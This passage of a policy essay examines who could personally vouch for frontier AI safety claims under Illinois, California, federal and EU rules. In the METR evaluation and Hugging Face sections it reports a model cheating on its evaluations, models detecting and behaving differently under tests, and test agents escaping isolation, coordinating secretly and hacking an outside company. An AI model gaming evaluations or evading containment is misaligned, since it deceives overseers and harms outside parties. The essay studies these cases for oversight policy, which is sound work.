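In August 2024, Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones. His office said opponents had misrepresented the clause and that a civil penalty would be enough to deter people from lying to the government. The bill still required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The perjury clause was already gone, so we can infer little from the veto about whether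 he would have accepted that clause.

The clause would probably have had a narrower effect than either side suggested. It would have deterred executives from signing statements they knew were false, as prosecutors allege happened at Brumadinho. It would have done little about an executive who signed without reading the evidence, unless prosecutors could prove that the signature was a knowing lie.

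The bill California's legislature passed also required annual outside audits signed by the lead auditor. It barred auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations and made them subject to civil penalties. California left mandatory audits out of the law it enacted a year later, but Illinois then took up the idea.

### What the Illinois lead auditor will certify

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit rule applies to any "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

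From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. Each audit report must contain "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit".

The meaning of the signature therefore depends on section 10, which mainly requires a company to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the kind of policy OpenAI and Anthropic already publish. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, applies safeguards, and reviews those safeguards before a release. It deals with catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The act lists the topics a framework must cover, but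 the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. A new model scores 55 percent, and the company releases it without the extra safeguards. The auditor confirms that staff ran the test, recorded the score correctly and reviewed it before the release, and so certifies that the company substantially complied with its framework. That certificate would still be true if, a year later, someone used the model to make a pathogen and experts agreed that the threshold should have been 40 percent.

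The signature certifies compliance, as it does on the British form for lighting columns. But an AI developer writes most of the framework that the auditor will check, whereas the designer of a lighting column must meet standards written by others.

One part of section 10 brings the auditor closer to assessing safety. It forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An audit of the whole section should therefore cover the developer's statements about that risk. If the developer in the example had announced that its model could not help anyone make a pathogen, the auditor would have to check whether the evidence justified the claim. The act does not specify how thoroughly the auditor must investigate, so a cautious one could keep the enquiry short.

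The lead auditor's report must describe any material departures from section 10, give the company's reasons for them and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. But the act does not define "substantially complied", so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same missed test.

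The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe what it removed and why. None of these grounds seems to cover the lead auditor's name, so the public should be able to see who signed.

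The company may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for a company that fears theft of its models, but they could leave a lead auditor unable to show, years later, what evidence supported the signature.

No executive has to sign anything comparable. Illinois requires each large developer to give the state three contacts for official enquiries, but it does not require an officer to certify the framework or the transparency report that accompanies a new model.

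### Can a penalty reach the auditor?

The penalties in SB 315 apply to developers. A large developer can be fined if it fails to commission an audit, makes a misleading statement about risk, fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of that.

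The act's rules on frontier AI impose no penalty on the audit firm or the lead auditor, even for a false certificate. They also do not give the lead auditor a licence that the state could revoke. The audit firm must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but the lead auditor does not have to be one of them.

The act creates no right for private citizens to sue over violations, but it leaves existing legal duties and remedies in place. A lead auditor who lied could be sued for fraud, and a careless one could be sued for negligence, though the claimant would face the usual difficulties in proving duty and causation. Victims of the pathogen in the example would probably lose such a case, because the auditor did the audit properly and the mistake was in a threshold that the auditor was not hired to set. An auditor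 who belonged to a licensed profession, such as accountancy, might also be disciplined by that profession.

The lead auditor will therefore mainly be risking their reputation, which will be tied to a published report. The nearest precedent is the naming of audit partners in the United States, which had little measurable effect on audit quality, although Illinois goes further by requiring a signature.

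The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it has a reason to prefer a lenient one, because a critical report goes to the attorney general, who can fine the company for breaking its own framework. To limit this pressure, the act bans payment that depends on the results and bars the developer and the audit firm from having a financial interest in each other. But the company can hire a different firm the following year, and if an auditor resigns or refuses to sign before delivering a report, the act doesn't require anyone to tell the state. Owners of Brazilian dams could escape a refusal by changing auditors, and an AI developer might be able to do the same.

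### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither makes a frontier developer commission an audit.

The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates people and firms that audit the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or carry out these audits. To register, auditors pay a fee and submit their business details, a description of their services and their standard procedure. The law requires no examination, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone listed.

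The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. This covers less than the Illinois signature, because the auditor vouches for how they worked and not for the results. The law also counts partnerships and corporations as auditors, so a firm may be able to sign without identifying the person who led the work.

California requires more in one respect, since the report must identify anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. Under such a rule, the engineer who reviewed the Miami bridge would have had to disclose in his letters that he had not assessed the joints, if they had been part of his agreed scope. Auditors must also keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years.

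An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their place on the register after notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The state can also refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the Board of Accountancy investigates instead, under its own powers. An accountant may therefore be risking their career, while a computer scientist who loses a registration can still do other work in AI.

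The law forbids auditors to negotiate for a job with a developer while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards, but according to CalMatters the legislature removed this restriction, so an auditor could seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The second law, SB 813, requires the state to work out by 1 January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These are bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, so the law covers the risks themselves as well as compliance. But developers do not have to hire such a body, and the law does not require its staff to sign personally. The state must also create procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a misrepresentation in an audit report, a conflict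 of interest or poor cybersecurity.

Earlier drafts offered developers more in return. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have presumed that a developer sued over injury or property damage had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. The person suing would have had to prove otherwise. In the final law, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a court can decide how much weight to give the audit, if any, depending on how careful it was.

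### A federal bill that would judge the risk itself

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes two outside checks. Large developers would undergo an annual audit of their compliance, much as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

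The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the pathogen example, the verifier would have to decide for itself whether the 60 percent threshold was low enough.

The public probably imagines that a safety audit includes this kind of judgement, but it is extremely hard to make. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $10 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes, but at 1 in 50 the expected harm is $20 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, and the verifier would also have to decide how to weigh new medicines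 or higher incomes against deaths.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, initially for up to 45 days. The bill separates the assessor from the decision-maker and gives a public official the power to refuse, which nobody clearly exercised in Miami.

The sponsors' summary says the bill would forbid material misrepresentations in a verifier's reports. The bill's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day are for violations by developers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up in practice. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *HR9925*, lists misrepresentation as one ground for revocation. These sanctions fall on the organisation, and the sponsors'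 summary mentions no named individual who would have to sign.

The bill would also override state rules on auditing frontier developers, including SB 315. If Congress passed it in this form before 2028, no lead auditor might ever sign an Illinois report. In the autumn, its passage looked far from certain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

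### The EU code and the White House accord

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that could pose society-wide risks, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. They also agree to use outside evaluators in many cases and to assign responsibility for these risks at every level of the company, including the board.

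The company therefore makes a claim about safety itself, and addresses it to a regulator. The code does not require an individual to certify that claim. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches its duties under the act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

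The White House accord has the least legal force, because it is voluntary and a court could not enforce it. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The executives who signed publicly committed to a way of running their companies, but did not vouch for any particular model.

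| Rule | Status | Who vouches | For what | What they can lose under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | A named lead auditor | The results of an audit of compliance | Nothing |
| California AB 1405 | Law; register by 2029 | A registered auditor, possibly a firm | That the audit followed the rules | Registration |
| California SB 813 | Law; voluntary for developers; criteria due by 2028 | A designated organisation | Its assessment of an AI system's risks | Designation |
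| FRONTIER Act | Bill; in committee in September 2026 | A licensed organisation | That safeguards make benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licence |
| EU code of practice | In use; voluntary way to meet binding duties | The developer | That the remaining risk is acceptable | A large fine under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | The developer | Its internal controls and outside audit | Nothing enforceable |

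### Who could carry out the audits?

There is no official count of the people or firms able to audit a frontier developer. California's register will eventually provide a partial count. The FRONTIER Act would require the head of Congress's audit agency to report every year on the market for verifiers and how independent they are from the AI industry.

The law firm Latham & Watkins makes the most specific forecast. It expects the Illinois requirements to shrink the pool of candidate auditors significantly in the short term, because traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI researchers may have no formal auditing experience or may be too close to the companies. The firm advises developers to start looking now, and suggests that cybersecurity auditing firms could acquire the missing expertise by 2028. It offers no figures and has an interest in telling clients to prepare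 early, but its reasoning is sound, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them.

Both states have made the shortage easier to overcome by testing the competence of the firm or team as a whole. An accountancy firm could supply the lead auditor and hire AI specialists for the technical work. This would probably produce enough signatures, but some lead auditors would be certifying work they could not have done or checked themselves, which an engineer in responsible charge of a bridge is not allowed to do.

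The rules on independence have a similar gap. Illinois forbids financial ties between the developer and the audit firm, but only requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest for individual members of the audit team. A specialist who still owned shares in a former employer could apparently work on its audit, as long as the report disclosed the shares.

Demand for these audits will also be small, because few companies train models of this size and earn more than $500 million a year. If there were eight such companies and four audit firms shared the work equally, each firm would have two clients. A firm that offended one of them could lose half of its income from frontier audits. A large accountancy firm could absorb the loss, but a specialist with no other business might not survive it. The specialists best able to question a developer's thresholds could therefore be the auditors most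 dependent on its fees.

Standards are scarce as well. Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that comes from financial auditing. California's AB 1405 requires recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", implying that there may be none for some systems. The first lead auditors in Illinois will have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough. Unless Congress intervenes, they could be signing a year before California's register opens.

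## What could an expert defensibly sign about a frontier model?

Personal liability for a mistaken opinion makes sense only if a competent expert could have avoided the mistake. A bridge engineer who misjudges a joint usually could have avoided the error, because there was an accepted way to calculate the joint's strength. People who assess frontier models may not be able to avoid such mistakes, even after weeks of careful testing.

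### Eleven hours or 270 hours

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. METR tried to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, so a model with an 11-hour horizon might finish an 11-hour task in minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated repeatedly in METR's tests. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out about the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

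| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years.

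METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Because its main measurement had failed, METR relied on indirect evidence from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

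### No settled standard of practice

A court would need to know what competent evaluators do to decide whether one was careless. Software malpractice claims raise the same difficulty. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that frontier AI safety cases had no established method and that experts disagreed about how much assurance the existing techniques gave. They advised decision-makers not to rely on these safety cases until the methods were more robust. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that standards bodies in other industries can guide safety work even where no statute requires a safety case, but that frontier AI does not yet have such guidance.

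Governments have started to fill the gap. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU, issued guidance for outside evaluators called *Best Practice* (2026). It tells them to define what they are measuring before they start, record each change they make to a test, and compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. But it covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of how likely a model is to misbehave, and of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. It also doesn't explain how to interpret the results.

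The best reply is that a court needs only a minimum standard. METR's choice to count cheating as failure was reasonable, and discarding those attempts would also have been defensible. It would be much harder to defend an evaluator who never looked for cheating, or who found it and published a time horizon of 11.3 hours without mentioning it. Either evaluator would deserve blame even though nobody knows the model's true time horizon.

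This reply works for how an expert runs and reports a test. It is weaker for concluding from test scores that a model is safe enough, because experts have not agreed on even a minimum standard for drawing that conclusion.

### Few past failures to learn from

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to check experts' predictions against, so an expert could misjudge the risk by a factor of 100 and never find out.

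But smaller failures happen, and experts can learn from them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board they used to plan the attack. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the rules.

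An expert who signs off on a later test can therefore ask whether it includes tasks the model may be unable to solve, and whether training rewarded cheating. An expert who knew about the incident would have little excuse for not asking. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what they would need, including the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data.

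Experts could also build a record on narrower predictions, such as "no tester will get past these safeguards within 90 days". Checking how often these came true would expose badly overconfident experts, although an expert who can predict whether safeguards will hold may still be bad at estimating the chance of a pandemic.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike steel, a frontier model can behave differently when it is being tested. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about how it was being evaluated.

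Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 chances to misbehave and it never does. A model that misbehaved 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. But this holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. If it behaves well because it has recognised the test, even 300,000 clean results might be very weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

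METR had a partial answer for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI let it read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI had also avoided training the model on that reasoning in ways that might teach it to hide its intentions. The model cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because, if OpenAI could catch these faults, it would probably notice more dangerous ones, such as a model systematically seeking power.

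Under this argument, as METR acknowledged, a later model that misbehaves much less may be safer or may have learned to avoid detection. METR said that ordinary testing before release cannot settle which is true and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. An expert can therefore sign "I read these transcripts and found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities", but could not yet defend a statement that it wasn't hiding them.

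### Models that change after the signature

An opinion about the risk from a few known partners using a model would not automatically apply to millions of strangers using it, even if the model stayed the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI published that card on the same day as METR's evaluation and planned to make the models generally available within weeks. A new system card followed 13 days later.

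In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and that the conclusion lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. Buhl and colleagues sketch how this could work in a safety case. The developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and for extra training that uses more than 10 percent of the original computing power. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case.

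This obstacle is the easiest to overcome. An expert can sign for one version of a model, with named safeguards and a named group of users, until a fixed date. The developer then has to tell the expert about any changes, and the expert shouldn't be responsible for those the developer concealed.

### Dependence on the developer

As with its report on GPT-5, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company was checking for confidential material, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

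Outside investigators faced similar limits after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first warning signs had appeared in May. The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, put their names to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and said they had spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They also said that, except where noted, OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions.

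Named experts can therefore sign for work done with limited access if they describe the limits. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for this purpose. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks testing a model through the developer's online interface and trusts most of what the developer says. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

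At the second level, auditors spend months on the work, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests. They can then state that they reproduced the results and that the company followed its release procedure. Audits at the two highest levels would try to rule out deliberate deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say these are not yet feasible.

Limited access is a good reason for an outsider to sign a narrower statement, but it doesn't excuse the developer's own staff, who can see the records. If an auditor has to assume that the company's test scores are accurate, someone at the company can sign a statement that they are.

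### Work by many people

One person rarely understands every part of a frontier model assessment. A biologist may design one test and a security engineer another, while a separate team builds the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* has more than 40 authors, and according to a note in the paper, they don't all endorse every claim in it, though the corresponding author, Miles Brundage, does.

A safety claim could use the same arrangement, with specialists signing for their own parts and one person signing for how the parts fit together. The second signature matters because a system can be unsafe even when every part is sound. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its public interface well but poorly secures the files that make up the model. An auditor who examined only the interface could miss the larger risk, since a thief who stole the files could run the model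 without its safeguards.

Whoever signs for the whole needs the power to order more tests and reject weak evidence, as an engineer in responsible charge can. Without that power, they would take the blame for work they could not control.

### Which of METR's sentences could someone sign?

METR's lead evaluator could sign a statement of which versions of GPT-5.6 Sol OpenAI supplied, which tests METR ran, and what result each scoring method produced. METR's records would show whether these factual claims were true.

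An expert could safely sign the statement that none of the time horizons is robust, even though it is an opinion. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and an evaluator would need a very good reason to treat either as reliable. Signing the statement would also be useful, because it would stop the developer from advertising whichever number it preferred as METR's finding.

A named person could defend METR's view that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, but only with a condition such as "assuming that the scores OpenAI gave us are accurate". The opinion would turn out to be wrong if better tests, on which the model could not cheat, showed a large lead.

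The evidence supports the conclusion about the "Critical" threshold less directly, because that conclusion also depends on how OpenAI defines the level. It is still defensible, because a model can be very good at well-defined software tasks and remain far from running AI research without people. A signatory should state that the conclusion relies on trends and on OpenAI's figures, so that readers don't mistake it for a result METR measured itself.

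METR did not claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was safe to release, and its evaluation could not have supported that claim because it focused on software and research ability. Testing whether a model can write programs reveals little about whether its safeguards would stop someone seeking help with a pathogen.

### Dividing a release claim

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and said that none reached "High" in AI self-improvement. It had added safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". A signatory would have to separate that claim into a fact about which safeguards exist, an opinion about how well they work, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

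Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers list each safety claim separately, with its scope, the evidence needed to check it and the main uncertainties. If no outsider can examine the evidence, even in confidence, the researchers should limit the claim to what the available evidence supports. The proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, but a developer could do the same before releasing a model.

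The table divides into parts the claim that an imaginary model is safe to release with its stated safeguards. The wordings, people and time limits are illustrative.

| Statement | Signatory | When it expires | What would show it was false or improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: "The model we tested is the one we will release, with the same safeguards." | The developer's release engineer | When anyone changes the model or safeguards | The files or settings do not match |
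| Fact: "No test agent has reached the internet or contacted another agent during these tests." | The developer's head of test security | After 24 hours, unless someone checks again | One outside connection or one message |
| Fact: "We ran the listed tests, and these results include every run." | The lead evaluator | Never as a record, but a changed model needs new tests | The logs contain a missing run or a different score |
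| Opinion: "The tests brought out nearly everything the model can do in biology." | An outside biology evaluator | After six months, or when a better testing method appears | Another team gets much higher scores from the same model |
| Opinion: "The safeguards will stop at least 99 percent of serious attempts to get help with a pathogen." | An outside safeguards tester | After three months, or when someone finds a new way past them | Substantially more than 1 percent of attempts succeed in a large, fair test |
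| Opinion: "The remaining risk of a catastrophe is below the company's limit." | The person in charge of the safety case | When a statement it relies on expires | The analysis left out a serious route to harm |
| Decision: "I accept the remaining risk and authorise public release on 1 March." | The chief executive | When a statement it relies on expires or fails | The chief executive lacked authority or knew that a statement had failed |

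Most of these statements could prove false within weeks. The opinion about the remaining risk is harder to test, because years without a catastrophe would not show that the estimate was right, and one catastrophe would not prove that a very low estimate had been unreasonable. Other experts could still check whether the analysis overlooked a known danger or relied on a test that had failed.

If the evidence is insufficient, the person in charge of the safety case should be able to write "I cannot tell whether the risk is below the limit". The chief executive could still authorise the release, but without an expert opinion to cite in support.

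### A claim about isolation that failed

Isolation matters to a release claim because agents that can reach the internet may look up test answers, which makes their scores unreliable. They may also harm outsiders before the developer has decided whether the model is safe to release.

OpenAI meant to keep many of its test agents off the internet and apart from one another. Its own timeline shows that an agent left a message for others on 12 May 2026 and that one reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the message board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

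In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended connection, OpenAI detected suspicious activity and began stopping the tests.

The statement "No test agent has reached the internet" would therefore have been true on 25 May and false the next day. One record of a connection was enough to show that it was false, without any theory of AI risk. It would have been fair to blame someone who signed the statement on 1 July without asking the monitoring staff.

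An engineer who had signed "agents cannot reach the internet" on 25 May would be harder to blame, because the agents used software flaws that OpenAI had not known about and that a careful engineer might also have missed. But "cannot" is a prediction about a system that is very good at finding flaws, and the engineer did not need to make it. A defensible statement would describe which routes the engineer had tested and when somebody last checked for connections.

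A named signatory might also have helped the warning reach the right person. OpenAI says the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was, although colleagues had seen signs of both in May. If one person had been responsible for the isolation claim, staff would have known whom to tell. A written rule that any connection ends the claim would also have given the staff on duty in June less room to let the test continue.

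The incident also weakens METR's reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring. When METR published its evaluation, agents had been using the message board for more than six weeks, and OpenAI had not yet understood the problem. METR could hardly have learned about the problem from OpenAI when OpenAI's own leaders had missed it, so its opinion was partly mistaken but not careless.

The agents behind most of the attack ran on an unreleased research model, though some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards for these tests. The incident therefore disproved a claim about isolation but did not show that the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.6 had failed.

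### Ten statements at 95 percent

A real release claim would probably need more statements than the table contains. Suppose it needs ten, that each is 95 percent likely to be true, and that they are independent, so that learning whether one is true reveals nothing about the others. The chance that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent

If ten experts each have good reason to be 95 percent confident in their own statement, and their errors are independent, there is still about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them is wrong. To be 95 percent sure that all ten statements are true, each would have to be about 99.5 percent likely.

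This does not mean a 40 percent chance of disaster. If safeguards stop 98 percent of attempts instead of the stated 99 percent, the statement about them is false and the developer loses its argument that the model is safe, but the model may still never hurt anyone.

Statements about the same model are seldom independent. Several might rely on the assumption that the model did not hide its abilities during testing. Suppose each of the ten statements is still 95 percent likely to be true overall, but there is a 3 percent chance that the model hid its abilities, which would make all ten false. If the statements are otherwise independent, the chance that all ten are true rises to about 79 percent. It would be 95 percent if the statements were either all true or all false, and 50 percent if no two could be false at once, because the ten 5 percent risks would add up.

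Dependence is more dangerous when one safeguard is supposed to back up another. Suppose a filter blocks dangerous requests, a monitor catches any that get through, and each misses 5 percent of the dangerous requests it checks. If they fail independently, both miss 0.25 percent of dangerous requests (0.05 × 0.05). If the same trick always defeats both, they both miss 5 percent, 20 times as many. The filter's tester and the monitor's tester could each have signed an accurate statement about their own safeguard, so whoever signs for the whole system has to find out whether one trick defeats both.

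## Should frontier AI safety judgements carry personal liability?

Some proposals for AI liability would punish individuals and others would protect them. These proposals conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different people: the employee who writes the safety case, the outside expert who endorses it and the executive who decides whether to release the model. The employee may see the most evidence but depends on the executive for a salary. The expert sees what the company chooses to show. The executive gains the most from a release and can delay it.

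A legislature could therefore, in one act, threaten the executive with prison, shield the expert from lawsuits and make the company compensate victims. The main proposals mostly leave out the employee.

### Executives who knew of the danger

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), he argues that AI executives can make billions from a decision while risking nothing personally if it endangers the public. Fines fall on the company, which can treat them as a business expense. He writes that his own legal responsibility for Nutrafol's products kept him awake and made him worry about dangers that weren't on any checklist.

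Tsetis would penalise executives who release a system they know poses serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish them for every failure, since nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. His investments could bias him in either direction, since personal liability might slow down companies he partly owns or, as he argues, help them win the public's trust.

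His point about fines is good. Suppose that fixing a fault would delay a release and cost the company $50 million in profit. Releasing without the fix adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster for which the company would have to pay $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. The company should delay the release. But an executive who owns 0.1 percent of the shares bears only $100,000 of that expected cost, and might collect a $5 million bonus for releasing the model on time. The company could solve this by changing the bonus, and would have good reason to if it expected to have to pay the $10 billion after a disaster.

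Some of the misconduct on Tsetis's list would be easier for a court to judge than the rest. An email can prove that an executive hid a test result, but whether a safety team had enough money is a matter of opinion, and there is no accepted figure to compare its budget with.

American food and drug law is stricter than what Tsetis proposes for AI. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found signs of rodents in a warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant to break the law, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to. The rule is tolerable partly because food executives know that their warehouses should be free of rodents. An executive who approves a frontier model has no comparably clear standard to meet.

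Some American politicians also want executives to face punishment. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against it. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time".

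The words "had reason to know" would stop a developer from escaping liability by not testing its agents. They would also extend the offence from dishonesty to carelessness. The leading developers already test their models for hacking skills, so they could hardly deny knowing about those skills, and a trial would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that senators negotiating a separate bill have discussed a similar duty to take reasonable precautions, but that Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

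The political objection to such rules is that they would hold back American companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who wants the creators of an AI that does illegal things to "face liability or criminal sanction". It also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposed an emergency session on AI rules, warned against smothering innovation and losing the race to China. This objection is weak against a penalty for hiding dangerous test results, because an honest company would lose very little. It is stronger if executives could go to prison for misjudging a safeguard, since they might hold back products that are safe enough.

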